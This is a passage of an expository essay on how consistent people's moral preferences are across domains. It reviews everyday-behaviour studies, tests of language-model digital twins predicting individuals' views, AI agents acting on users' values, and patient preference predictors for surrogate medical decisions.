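
Laboratory studies and staged encounters record only a few acts per person. Bollich, Doris and colleagues (2015), in *Eavesdropping on Character*, collected far more by having 186 adults carry a recorder that switched on for 30 to 50 seconds every 9 to 18 minutes over one or two weekends. Research assistants went through 19,063 recordings that contained speech and noted each time a participant did any of 14 things, such as thanking, apologizing, offering help, bragging or blaming someone.

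People differed widely. On average they expressed gratitude in 3.2% of the recordings, but one woman did so in 17.5%, and 16 people never did. The researchers recorded 73 adults on two weekends about ten weeks apart. The frequency of a behavior on the first weekend correlated on average at 0.52 with its frequency on the second. The use of morally neutral words, such as prepositions and numbers, was about as stable, at 0.45.

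Individual behaviors varied widely around the average. Offering help correlated at 0.83 across the two weekends and criticizing at 0.58, but expressing gratitude correlated at only 0.05 and bragging at 0.01. Bragging is rare, and the assistants often disagreed about whether they had heard it, so its low correlation may mostly reflect poor measurement. They recognized gratitude reliably, so poor measurement doesn't explain its low correlation.

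The correlations between different moral behaviors averaged 0.26 in absolute value. This overstates how much good behaviors go together, because negative correlations raise the average as much as positive ones. One of the three groups also had only 11 people, few enough for chance to produce sizable correlations. As with the schoolchildren, how often someone does one thing predicts how often they will do it again better than it predicts how often they will do something else.

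Bollich and colleagues note that they didn't compare settings. They recorded people at weekends, and two of the three groups included people with serious illnesses, so someone may have offered help constantly because they lived with a sick partner rather than because they were unusually helpful. To separate the effects of character from those of circumstances, researchers would have to record the same people at home and at work and note what was going on each time. Little research of this kind exists, and *A foundation beam for studying morality from a personological point of view* (2015) suggests that lingering doubts about whether robust moral traits exist may have discouraged it.

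Researchers can also study daily life by repeatedly asking people what they have just done, as Wilhelm Hofmann and three colleagues did for a 2014 paper in *Science*. According to Pacific Standard's *Searching for Everyday Morality*, people who had done a good deed were about 5% less likely than average to do another later that day, and about 4% more likely to do something bad. This effect, which psychologists call moral licensing, is small, but it means that a person can act differently later in the day because of what they did earlier.

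Hofmann's team also found that religious and nonreligious people were equally likely to do good or bad things, as MindBlog's *Morality in real life versus the lab* (2014) reports. In questionnaires, religious people tend to express more concern for distant strangers. If that concern affects their daily behavior, the effect was too small to show up in this study or took forms that people didn't report.

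### From conduct back to moral preference

A child can believe that copying is wrong and copy anyway, so these findings do not show that people's moral preferences change from one setting to the next. As part of the same project, Hartshorne and May wrote separate tests of whether children knew right from wrong.

Suppose each child has a fixed opinion of how wrong cheating is, and this opinion accounts for 23% of the variation in behavior on every test. The rest comes from things that vary independently from test to test, such as how much a child wants to win a race or how well they already know the answers. Any two tests would then correlate at 0.23, the observed figure, even though no child's opinion changed. A child's opinion would correlate with their behavior on any one test at √0.23, or 0.48, about twice the correlation between two tests.

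Conduct can also look more consistent than the preferences behind it. A timid child may neither steal coins nor use an answer key because they are terrified of getting caught. Similarly, some adults thank everybody out of habit. In both cases, conduct in one setting helps predict conduct in another, but the correlation comes from fear or habit rather than a view about right and wrong.

The effect of temptation may also depend on a person's disposition. Markowitz and Levine (2021) argue this about honesty in *It's the Situation and Your Disposition*, for which they gave 114 people a chance to cheat for gain in situations that encouraged or discouraged it. When cheating is easy and profitable, a person's scruples may decide whether they cheat. But nearly everyone will be honest when a supervisor is watching, so an observer will learn little about their scruples. The same person could therefore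 behave very differently in a closely supervised hospital and an unsupervised forest without any difference in moral outlook.

Experiments have this problem too. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez cite warnings from the economists Steven Levitt and John List that people in a laboratory know they are being studied and face stakes unlike those in ordinary life. Wang and Navarro-Martinez found, for example, that the students who gave nothing in the square had, on a different day, given charity an average of €1.96 of the €5 the experimenter supplied.

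Suppose Ruth's brother needs a kidney, and a friend at the hospital offers to move him up the list. If she accepts, we learn that her respect for the queue has a limit, which no questionnaire about strangers would have shown. But we don't learn whether she now thinks jumping the queue is right or did it despite thinking it wrong. She would want the hospital to let everyone else do it only if she thought it was right.

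## Tests of whether language models can predict a person's views in another domain

So far the stranger has had to guess Ruth's view of the wood from one or two of her other answers. A language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to produce plausible text, can take in hundreds of her answers at once and might pick up connections that no survey researcher thought to measure. Researchers test this with digital twins. They give a model one person's earlier answers, have it respond as that person would, and compare its responses with the person's own.

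### Interviews about healthcare, surveillance and zoning

*HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct test of transfer between domains. A chatbot interviewed people about universal healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning (the rules on what may be built where), asking for their reasons and following up on their replies. The researchers then gave a model part of an interview and set it two tasks.

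One task was to infer a belief the person had stated elsewhere, such as whether more reliable technology would make them more or less favorable to cameras. The other was to predict how the person would revise their view if the facts changed, for example if the authorities kept footage for only two days. A predicted revision counted as correct if it came within two points on a ten-point scale or one point on a five-point scale.

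More than 120 people took part, and the researchers kept 54 after checking the quality of their answers. They asked the questions again two weeks later to see how often people gave the same answers, but only 13 people's answers were usable. The table shows the results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and for three comparisons that don't use a language model.

| Basis of the prediction | Beliefs | Revisions |
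|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, person's interview on the same topic | 74.66% | 63.11% |
| GPT-4o, person's interview on a different topic | 58.56% | 44.64% |
| GPT-4o, demographic details only | 58.49% | 39.83% |
| GPT-4o, another person's interview on the same topic | 54.45% | 39.30% |
| Always the most common answer | 65.77% | 58.18% |
| Random guessing | 51.89% | 43.12% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 84.84% | 85.66% |

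GPT-4o inferred a person's beliefs with practically the same accuracy when it had an interview on a different topic as when it had only the person's age, education and similar details. For revisions, the interview raised accuracy by about five points over the demographic details, but the result was still barely better than random guessing.

GPT-4o inferred 71.68% of beliefs correctly when given five questions and answers from the interview on the same topic, 13 percentage points more than when given a whole interview on another topic.

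These averages combine results that differ widely between topics. GPT-4o correctly inferred 65% of people's beliefs about zoning from their interviews about surveillance, compared with 53% from demographic details. But with people's interviews about healthcare, its accuracy on surveillance was 59%, down from 66% with demographic details alone. Interviews about zoning lowered its accuracy on healthcare from 56% to 52%. Each topic had only 108 to 126 belief questions, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Still, surveillance and zoning may have more in common for these people than either has with healthcare, because both involve what neighbors and local officials may do.

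Li and colleagues ran the same test on Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba. It inferred 56% of beliefs from the same person's interview on a different topic, and 60% from another person's interview on the same topic. The researchers conclude that the models mostly match words and ideas within a topic and don't form a picture of a person that holds across topics.

The models had the most trouble predicting whether a person would revise a view at all. On healthcare, GPT-4o predicted this correctly only 49% of the time, but it got the direction of change right 89% of the time. The models tended to predict that people would keep their stated views.

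Newer models did only slightly better on the same topic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 inferred 76% of beliefs and predicted 69% of revisions, compared with 73% and 67% for GPT-5.1. The researchers tested transfer between topics only with GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B, both far behind the leading models of late 2026. A better model might find connections that these two missed, if any exist.

### Whether the model or the person is at fault

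GPT-4o's drop from 75% to 59% could be because people's views in one domain are unrelated to their views in the other, or because the views are related and the model failed to detect the connection. If Ruth's views on surveillance have nothing to do with her views on zoning, no predictor, however capable, could infer one from the other.

Part of GPT-4o's poor accuracy must come from the model itself. Always guessing the most common answer would be right 66% of the time, without any information about the person. GPT-4o did worse than that, though it wasn't shown how other people had answered. Its accuracy on surveillance also fell when it received people's views on healthcare, whereas a careful predictor would have ignored an interview that didn't help.

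The remaining gap, from 66% to 75%, may well exist because people's views in one domain are only weakly related to their views in another. Suppose 66% of people give the same answer to a question about zoning, and people's leanings on it correlate at 0.2 with their views on healthcare. The common answer is then the best guess for everyone except the roughly 2% of people whose views on healthcare are more than about two standard deviations from the average, in the direction associated with the less common answer. Even a predictor that used the correlation perfectly would therefore predict the common answer for nearly everyone and be right about 66% of the time.

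This makes accuracy a poor way to look for weak connections between domains. The low scores in the transfer test are compatible with either a correlation of 0.2 or no correlation between people's views on healthcare and zoning. A better test would use questions that split people evenly, or measure whether the model ranks people correctly.

The retest figure of about 85% isn't a strict ceiling for the model either. Suppose a person departs from their usual answer to a two-option question with probability e, independently each time. Their answers on two occasions then match with probability

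(1 − e)² + e²

For this to equal 0.85, e has to be about 0.08. A predictor that always gave the person's usual answer would be right 92% of the time. If some people are much less consistent than others, that 92% would be lower, though never below 85%. The 85% is uncertain by about five points either way because only 13 people took the retest.

A language model's predictions may fail partly because people's views in the two domains are only weakly related. To find out how much of the failure this explains, researchers can train an ordinary statistical model on other people who have answered questions in both domains. If that model can't find a connection either, the language model probably isn't missing much. Nobody has done this for the three policies, but other researchers have done it with digital twins built from long surveys.

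### How a twin can be accurate and still miss the person

In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,058 Americans for almost two and a half hours each. The topics of the 500 questions included personality, reasoning ability and economic preferences. The researchers held back the answers to 17 tasks, mostly classic experiments on biases in judgment, and had GPT-4.1-mini predict them from each person's other answers.

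The twins' average accuracy was 71.72%. When people repeated the tasks a few weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers with an accuracy of 81.72%, so the twins were nearly 88% as accurate as the people themselves.

That percentage overstates how well the twins predicted people's answers, because random guessing scored 59.17%. The measure gives partial credit for near misses. On a seven-point scale, a prediction of 6 for someone who answered 5 scores 0.83. The twins scored 12.55 points above random guessing, while people repeating their own answers scored 22.55 points above it, so the twins achieved about 56% of people's improvement over guessing.

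Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, and 1,784 did. The studies measured 164 outcomes, including attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. This time the researchers used GPT-4.1 and also checked how well the twins' answers correlated with those of the people they represented.

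| What GPT-4.1 received | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic details | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

By the same-side formula, a correlation of 0.197 means that a twin falls on the same side of the median as its person about 56% of the time, compared with about 55% for twins given only demographic details. The third row shows a small correlation even though the model had no information about anyone, because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question and the model's answers varied slightly between versions.

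The correlation was lower for political questions, and for questions where one answer is more socially acceptable than the others. It was higher for questions about helping others, conflict and personality. Moral questions can fall into any of these groups, so the average of 0.197 may overstate the correlation for some moral questions and understate it for others.

A small example with made-up answers on a seven-point scale shows how accuracy can be high while the correlation is low.

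| | Ruth | Omar | Jan | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual answer | 4 | 5 | 6 | | |
| Prediction of the typical answer | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Prediction in the right order | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.50 | 1 |

Predicting 5 for everybody is never off by more than a point, but it doesn't show how Ruth differs from Jan. Strictly, the correlation is undefined when all the predictions are the same, and researchers count it as zero. The predictions in the bottom row are far off for all three people but put them in the right order.

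The twins were much more like the middle row. Their answers varied less than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answers differed from the person's own by about a quarter of the scale, but from those GPT-4.1 gave without any personal information by only 17.5% of the scale. Personal information moved the twins' answers in roughly the right direction, but by much too little.

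The size of a correlation also depends on how researchers compute it. An earlier study, which built twins of more than 1,000 people from two-hour interviews, reported much higher correlations. But as Peng and colleagues point out, it computed each one across all the questions one person answered, rather than comparing different people's answers to the same question. Such a correlation can be high even if a twin only predicts the typical answers, because different people's answers can follow a similar pattern, as when left-wing and right-wing people closely agree on which wrongs are worse.

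Peng and colleagues also ran the kind of check that would help with the three policies. They trained XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method, on up to 650 people's answers to each new question, together with those people's 500 earlier answers, and used it to predict how the remaining people had answered. Even with this training data, its average correlation stayed below 0.29, which means it predicted the correct side of the median at most 59% of the time. The twins, which had no access to anyone's answers to the new questions, did about as well as XGBoost did when it was trained on 180 people.

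So most of the shortfall doesn't seem to come from GPT-4.1. The 500 earlier answers don't contain much information about the new ones, at least in a form that either method can use. A larger training sample might raise XGBoost's result somewhat above 0.29. The survey included questions about empathy and concern for the environment, but only a small part of it dealt with moral views. Answers to a survey full of moral dilemmas might better predict Ruth's other moral judgments.

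### Newer models and better-chosen information

Newer models have made little difference in these tests. When Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, none did better overall than GPT-4.1, which reached a correlation of 0.232 with the randomness in its answers turned off. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) repeated the 17 tasks with six other models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash, Gemma-4-31B and gpt-oss-120b. Accuracy ranged from 67.8 to 72.0%, so the best model did about as well as GPT-4.1-mini. Correlations across people were mostly below 0.30, and on about half the tasks they were no higher than random answers would give.

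One of those tasks resembles a sacrificial dilemma. A flu kills 10% of the people who catch it, and a vaccine prevents it but kills 5% of those who take it. About 45% of the people surveyed refused the vaccine, perhaps because they would rather risk a death from the disease than one from their own decision. With GPT-4.1-mini, only 4% of the twins' answers were refusals. Zhang and Ma report refusal rates of 0.2% for Gemma-4-31B, 5.3% for gpt-oss-120b and 9.4% for DeepSeek V3.1.

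The models can therefore get the typical answer wrong and show agreement where people are almost evenly split. This also happened with a political question, where about 45% of people supported more deportations but 74% of the answers from twins using GPT-4.1-mini opposed them.

Giving the models more information about a person doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes Florès's reanalysis of the Twin-2K-500 data, in which accuracy was 0.765 with demographic details alone and 0.757 with 500 of the person's own answers. A few profile variables also predicted the twins' answers better than the real people's, so the twins were more stereotypical than the people they stood for. As in the made-up example, the 500 answers could still have improved the order in which the twins ranked people, despite the slightly lower accuracy.

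In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4, Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral people's Facebook posts and had the models fill in a personality questionnaire as those people. Including the posts didn't consistently improve the models' answers. The models did best with people who had average personality scores, and often gave answers near the middle of the scale for people with very high or very low scores.

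When Di Cursi and colleagues replaced the posts with a person's actual personality scores, GPT-4 turned them into fairly consistent answers, especially for extraversion and neuroticism. It was much better at applying a description of a person than at inferring one from their writing. If the same is true of moral views, a model may do better with a direct statement about Ruth, such as "prior claims matter a great deal to her," than with pages of her conversation.

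The relevance of the information also seems to matter more than the amount. When Zhang and Ma had models predict answers to a personality questionnaire, giving them only the parts of a survey most closely related to personality worked nearly as well as giving them the whole survey, and occasionally better. Demographic details alone worked less well. This fits the results on zoning and surveillance, where five answers on the relevant topic were more useful than a whole interview on another.

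Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026), in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, went further by having a program search for the survey answers relevant to predicting which products people would buy at a given price. Using 20 people's choices among 20 products, the program chose two tendencies to measure, restraint in spending and a liking for unusual brands. It measured them with seven survey questions and wrote a rule for when each should affect a prediction. The researchers then tested the rule on 30 other people and 20 other products.

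Given the full survey, GPT-5.4-nano correctly predicted 57.3% of people's choices in one round of the survey and 55.8% in a later one. Given the seven answers and the rule, it correctly predicted 62.3% and 62.6%. People made the same choice in both rounds 85% of the time. The larger GPT-5.4 wasn't significantly better with the full survey than the small model was with the seven answers, though a test with 30 people could easily miss a modest difference.

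This method resembles measuring Ruth's respect for prior claims directly and then working out which decisions it affects. But Deng and colleagues show only that the rule works for new people and new products. All the decisions were about shopping, so the program never had to match the considerations in a decision about a forest with those in a decision about a hospital.

Some twins capture individual differences when the new questions are very similar to the old ones. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026) used 301 young adult smokers' ratings of how effective they found various messages. Twins given a person's earlier ratings made more varied predictions and captured some of that person's own pattern. Noise in the human ratings limited how accurate the predictions could be.

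*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that training a model on human behavior can improve prediction in some settings, and that one model trained this way, Centaur, has predicted the behavior of new participants and the results of new experiments. But when Peng and colleagues built their twins on Centaur, the results were worse than with GPT-4.1. They suspect this may be partly because Centaur is based on an older Llama model and partly because their questions differed from the ones it was trained on.

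### Kidney choices by people who change their answers

Predicting a person's moral choices is easier within one domain than across domains, but people's inconsistency makes it harder even within one. In the kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues, 52 people answered enough questions over two weeks for the researchers to estimate each person's weights for each session. The researchers then used each session's weights to predict that person's choice between every possible pair of patients.

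They used logistic regression, a standard statistical method that fits the kind of weighted sum described earlier. On average, the predictions from two sessions with the same person agreed on 82.7% of the pairs, compared with 77.7% for two different people. Ruth's weights from this week would therefore match the predictions from her weights next week only about five percentage points more often than another participant's weights would.

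The gap would probably be larger with more data. To compare different people's weights, the researchers used all of each person's sessions, which gives less noisy estimates than one session does. They also simulated people who followed a fixed set of rules without making mistakes. Predictions from two of a simulated person's sessions still agreed on only 89.3% of the pairs, because a single session of 60 choices isn't enough to determine a person's weights exactly.

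Predictions from different sessions agreed only 67% of the time for one participant, but 90% for another. Among pairs of different people, agreement ranged from 53% to 97%. Some people's kidney choices would therefore be easier to predict from a like-minded stranger's answers than from their own answers on another day.

People seem to have changed many of their answers because the decision was close, as they seem to with sacrificial dilemmas. They changed their answers more often when their own weights gave the two patients similar scores. Lack of attention doesn't seem to be the main reason for the changes, because on the three pairs that divided people, participants took longer when they departed from their usual choice than when they made it. On one pair, they took 13.7 seconds on average instead of 9.1.

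Keswani and colleagues measured how much this instability worsens predictions. Of their 404 participants, 147 were relatively steady in both their answers and their estimated weights, and 153 were relatively unsteady in both. The researchers compared how well three small models predicted each group's choices.

Two of the models were neural networks (programs that learn patterns by adjusting many numerical connections), which the researchers trained separately on each person's choices. One of these had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unsteady group than for the steady group. The researchers trained the third model, the 2019 language model GPT-2, on everyone's choices together. Its error rate was only 5 points higher for the unsteady group, but it made more errors than the individual networks in every group, because a model of the whole population misses much of what makes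 steady people predictable.

We can't tell from these results how well a current language model would predict kidney choices. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compares large language models' own choices with people's on 14 pairs of patients who differ in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. It discusses further training to make the models represent a wider range of morally plausible choices, closer to the range of human judgments. As with the flu vaccine, a model that favors one answer too strongly can't represent the disagreement among people.

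Predictions for unsteady people also tended to get worse with time. Keswani and colleagues trained a network on each person's choices in one session and tested it on later ones. For the unsteady group, errors increased significantly as more questions went by in three of the four training sessions. The increase was smaller for the other participants. If Ruth is in the unsteady group, a model trained on her kidney choices may be out of date after two weeks, even for predicting her other kidney choices.

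## Extending a person's known values to new decisions made by AI

An AI agent that handles someone's money, mail or medical appointments will eventually face a decision its user has never thought about. Some engineers want to prepare the agent for such decisions by giving it the user's values instead of a record of past choices. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2025) write in *ValuePilot* that human values "serve as stable, transferable signals", which would let an agent act appropriately in new situations.

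In Luo and colleagues' program, users rate the importance of six values, including security, curiosity and fairness, from 0 to 1. A neural network estimates how far each possible action serves or violates each value, and the program combines these estimates with the user's ratings to rank the actions. In a test with 40 people and 11 household scenarios, the program's top action matched the person's first choice 46.1% of the time. GPT-5, given the same ratings, matched it 38.0% of the time. Without the personal ratings, the program's match rate fell to 31.8%, so knowing a person's values helped.

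However, the researchers had told participants to rank the actions in line with the values they had just rated. People who haven't received that instruction may follow their stated values less closely. The "new" scenarios were also all set in the home. The result gives some reason to think that values carry over from one situation at home to another, but the study didn't test whether they carry over between other settings, such as an office and a hospital.

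### Learning a value or something that went with it

Even if Ruth's values are stable, an AI assistant has to work out what they are. Suppose it has seen her side with the patient at the head of the kidney queue and with the two long-serving employees, who were probably also the older people in each case. The assistant will let the town cut down the old wood if it learns that she respects prior claims, but will mistakenly try to save the wood if it learns that she favors whatever is older.

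*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models learn a user's values or stylistic preferences from the user's past choices. A model reads 5, 20 or 40 choices by an imaginary user. For example, the user might always prefer an AI tool that avoids harm and writes formally to one that promotes justice and writes informally. The model must then predict whether the user would choose a tool that avoids harm but writes informally or one that promotes justice but writes formally. The score is the share of predictions that follow the value rather than the style. The values came from Ross's list of duties and Schwartz's list of values.

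The nine models averaged 0.30, and all of them scored below the 0.50 expected from random guessing. They did no better with 40 examples than with 5. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the average to 0.25, and explicitly telling the models to go by the underlying value raised it only to 0.33.

The 0.30 is weak evidence against the models, because the user's choices fitted both explanations equally well. A model that relied on the writing style hadn't overlooked any evidence, and Ashkinaze and colleagues say that predicting the value isn't always the reasonable choice. The 0.33 is more worrying, since the researchers had told the models which kind of explanation to use. When the researchers named the values, the models were good at telling which option matched which value, so their difficulty seems to be in inferring values from a person's choices.

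All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better. But the test was easier in one respect than an agent's task would be, because the examples and the final question came from the same field, such as legal work or healthcare.

Better examples would help any model. If Ruth's assistant asked her to choose between a young patient who has waited seven years and an old one who joined the list last month, her answer would help distinguish between the two explanations. Forty more choices in which the older patient has also waited longer would leave both explanations possible.

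### How far to move the guess

Suppose the assistant has measured Ruth's strictness in one domain accurately and wants to estimate it in another. Assume a correlation of 0.31 between any two domains, the average that Kodapanakkal and colleagues' surveys imply for how strongly people moralize different uses of data. Put everyone's scores on a scale where the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. For a person with a score of x in the known domain, the scores in the new domain have

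expected value = r × x

spread = √(1 − r²)

If Ruth is 2 standard deviations above average in the known domain, which makes her stricter than about 98% of people, her expected score in the new one is 0.31 × 2 = 0.62 standard deviations above average. The standard deviation around that expected score is 0.95, almost as large as the population's. Her expected score is therefore 0.62 / 0.95 = 0.65 of these smaller standard deviations above average, so on a normal curve she has about a 74% chance of being above average in the new domain.

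Few people are that extreme. For someone half a standard deviation above average, the chance is only 56%.

The assistant could also average Ruth's scores across several domains. With k known domains, the correlation between the average and a new domain is

r × √k / √(1 + (k − 1) × r)

| Known domains | Correlation with a new domain | Same side of the median, all people | Chance of being above average, for someone whose combined score is 2 standard deviations above average |
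|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 60% | 74% |
| 5 | 0.46 | 65% | 85% |
| Unlimited | 0.56 | 69% | 91% |

Averaging a person's preferences over more known domains can't raise their correlation with preferences in a new domain above √0.31, or 0.56. Averaging cancels out whatever is peculiar to each known domain and leaves the person's general tendency, which accounts for 31% of the variation in the new domain. The other 69% comes from noise and from how people respond to that particular domain, and more information about other domains doesn't help predict either.

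These figures hold only if the scores follow a joint normal distribution, every pair of domains correlates equally, and Ruth belongs to the population that the researchers surveyed. The 0.31 may also be too high for domains as different as kidneys and forests.

In reality, some domains correlate more strongly than others, and an agent can take advantage of that. A single domain that correlates at 0.60 with the new one is more informative than an unlimited number that correlate at 0.31. If Ruth were 2 standard deviations above average in that single domain, the chance that she is above average in the new one would be 93%. Any single domain with a correlation above 0.46 is more informative than the five average domains together. GPT-4o likewise did better with five answers on the right topic than with a whole interview on another.

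An agent also needs to know how other people would decide before it can predict a person's decision from their rank. Suppose 80% of people would accept a certain trade, and only those more than 0.84 standard deviations above average in strictness would refuse it. Ruth's expected score is 0.62, with a standard deviation of 0.95, so she has a 41% chance of refusing. That is about twice the 20% rate for people in general, but she is still more likely to accept.

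### Asking, guessing, following the majority or waiting

How sure the agent needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. If a question divides people evenly, with those above average in strictness refusing and the rest accepting, the agent's guess about Ruth is right 74% of the time. Her own answer isn't perfectly reliable either, since participants made their usual choice only about 87% of the time on the kidney pairs that divided people. If Ruth is equally consistent here, asking her would prevent about 13 mistakes in every 100 decisions. Asking is therefore worthwhile if one mistake is worse for her than about eight interruptions.

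For someone only half a standard deviation above average, the guess is right 56% of the time, and asking prevents about 31 mistakes in 100. Asking is worthwhile for this person if a mistake is worse than about three interruptions. The agent should therefore ask most often when it has the least information about the person. The answer also helps with later decisions in the same domain, so asking early is more valuable than asking late.

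Acting on a weak guess makes sense when the decision is minor and easy to undo. If the agent puts Ruth's spare cash in a fund that excludes logging companies and tells her so, she can reverse the decision tomorrow.

The population's view is often the best guess when nobody can ask the person and the question isn't evenly split. For the trade that 80% of people accept, refusal is the likelier answer only for someone more than 2.7 standard deviations (0.84 / 0.31) above average in the known domain, which is about one person in 300. But predicting acceptance for everyone else always produces the wrong decision for the fifth who would refuse, and a person with unusual views on many subjects would hardly benefit from a personal agent.

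If a mistake can't be undone, the agent can wait or hand the decision to someone with the authority to make it. Nobody can replace an old wood once it is felled, so an agent voting on Ruth's behalf should try to postpone the vote until it can reach her. Waiting also has a downside, because the houses that the timber money would have paid to insulate stay cold in the meantime.

A refusal to trade is harder to handle. Suppose one person in five refuses to sell each of two things at any price, and the two refusals correlate at 0.19, the average in Lim and Baron's survey. Then 35% of the people who refuse the first sale also refuse the second, compared with 16% of the others. An agent that ignored the first refusal would miss that these people are about twice as likely as the others to refuse the second sale. But if it applied the refusal to every domain, it would be wrong about the second sale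 for 65% of them and would turn down trades they wanted.

It is worse for an agent to sell something a person holds sacred, which they may never forgive, than to turn down a good offer, which only loses them some money. So if Ruth has said that nobody should buy a place in the kidney queue, her agent should treat that as a firm rule in that domain and not look for exceptions, even though many people can think of some when researchers ask them. The first time it is about to trade something similar in another domain, it should check with her, even if it would normally have gone ahead.

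### A patient who can no longer answer

Doctors can't ask patients who are unconscious or have severe dementia what treatment they want, so they usually turn to a surrogate, often a close relative, who is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen. Ethicists call this standard substituted judgment.

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, and the surrogates tried to predict their answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates whom the patients had chosen did no better than other relatives, and talking about the patient's wishes beforehand didn't make the predictions more accurate.

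*Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* reports that surrogates correctly predicted what treatment patients would want in their current state of health 79% of the time, but only 58% of the time for treatment after the onset of dementia. Even people who had lived with the patient for years seem to have had trouble extending what they knew to an unfamiliar situation. However, some of the drop may be because patients disagree more with one another about treatment after dementia, which would make their wishes harder to guess.

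The three researchers then compared surrogates with a simple rule based on what most Americans want. The rule predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases and the surrogates in 78.4% (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007, *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*). Both figures are higher than 68% because the scenarios that suited the comparison were easier to predict than average.

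Relatives may know something useful about a patient's wishes even if they predict them no more accurately than a rule that assumes every patient wants what most people want. In one national survey, 75% of adults said they wouldn't want doctors to keep them alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. The rule would be right about all of these adults and wrong about all the others. Relatives could be just as accurate overall by misjudging some of the majority and recognizing some of the minority, in which case combining their predictions with the rule might work better than using either alone.

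In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) describe S, a 26-year-old woman who has been in a vegetative state for six months after a cardiac arrest. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. Earp and colleagues propose creating a digital twin for such cases by training a language model on material such as the patient's emails, medical records and answers to questionnaires, and then asking it what the patient would want.

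They expect the model to pick up the underlying structure of a person's preferences and so be useful in situations that no survey has covered. They make the same assumption about a choice between life and death that Luo and colleagues make about household decisions. Much of their evidence came from models that predict film ratings and survey answers, and they admit that it is "no small leap" from there to medical decisions.

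Earp and colleagues hadn't completed or formally tested a full prototype by April 2026. The closest test is *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, in which Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. They trained one model on demographic details, another on information that medical records are likely to contain, and a third on richer personal information. All three predicted these preferences more accurately than the participants' partners did, and the best accuracy was 70.6%. But the test covered only one familiar question, and the models learned from other people's answers to it. A twin would often have to make predictions without such answers.

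In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) had 15 people train a language-model prototype to speak for them in planning their future care. They report 86.7% agreement with it. This suggests that people can teach a model to represent them when they set out to do so, which is much easier than reconstructing the wishes of someone like S from her old emails.

In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) also point to digital twins built from two-hour interviews, which predicted people's answers about 85% as accurately as people reproduced them two weeks later. They suggest that 85% accuracy would be much better than most surrogates manage. But the twins' 85% is relative to people's own consistency. If people repeat their answers 80% of the time, the twins' accuracy is 68%, the same as surrogates'.

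In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Beatrice Marchegiani (2026) argues that a personalized patient preference predictor (P4), a model trained on a patient's own writing, fails whether or not the patient left relevant statements. If a patient once wrote that she would hate to live on a feeding tube, her family should read that message with its date and context, because a model trained on it can't show whether she was joking. If she wrote nothing relevant, the model will fill the gap with patterns from the general population, but its answer will still seem specific to her. Marchegiani would prefer software that finds a patient's relevant statements and shows them word for word.

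In an intermediate case, S left hundreds of remarks that each bear only slightly on the decision. A statistical model might be able to weigh them all, which a relative couldn't do. Combining five domains did improve the guess in the example with a correlation of 0.31. But so far digital twins have gained little from hundreds of such answers, so Marchegiani's argument is close to right in practice, even if it leaves out this case.

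Earp and colleagues respond to doubts about accuracy by arguing that the twin only has to improve on what happens now, and that it would advise families rather than replace them. They suggest that the twin show how uncertain each prediction is, so that families don't trust it too much. This would be essential because a language model can word a 56% guess as confidently as a 95% one.

Other critics think even an accurate prediction would not fully respect the patient. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, put a patient's expressed wishes first, presumed wishes second and best interests third. Someone who writes an advance directive (instructions for their future care) is making a decision, while a prediction is only evidence about what they might have decided. Funer and Hempeler therefore want engineers to do more to help people record their wishes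 while they still can.

Earp and colleagues answer that decades of campaigns have persuaded too few people to write advance directives, and that directives often don't fit the situation that arises. They also mention a proposal to combine the two approaches, in which a digital twin could draft a directive for the person to correct while still well. The model's weak guesses would then prompt corrections, which would count as the person's own decisions.

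Some errors would remain because people's preferences change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care unpredictably. Families may also want something other than accuracy. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates liked the idea of a predictor, but a common view was that surrogates, rather than the patient's preferences, should determine how decisions are made. The other five said they wouldn't use one because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests.

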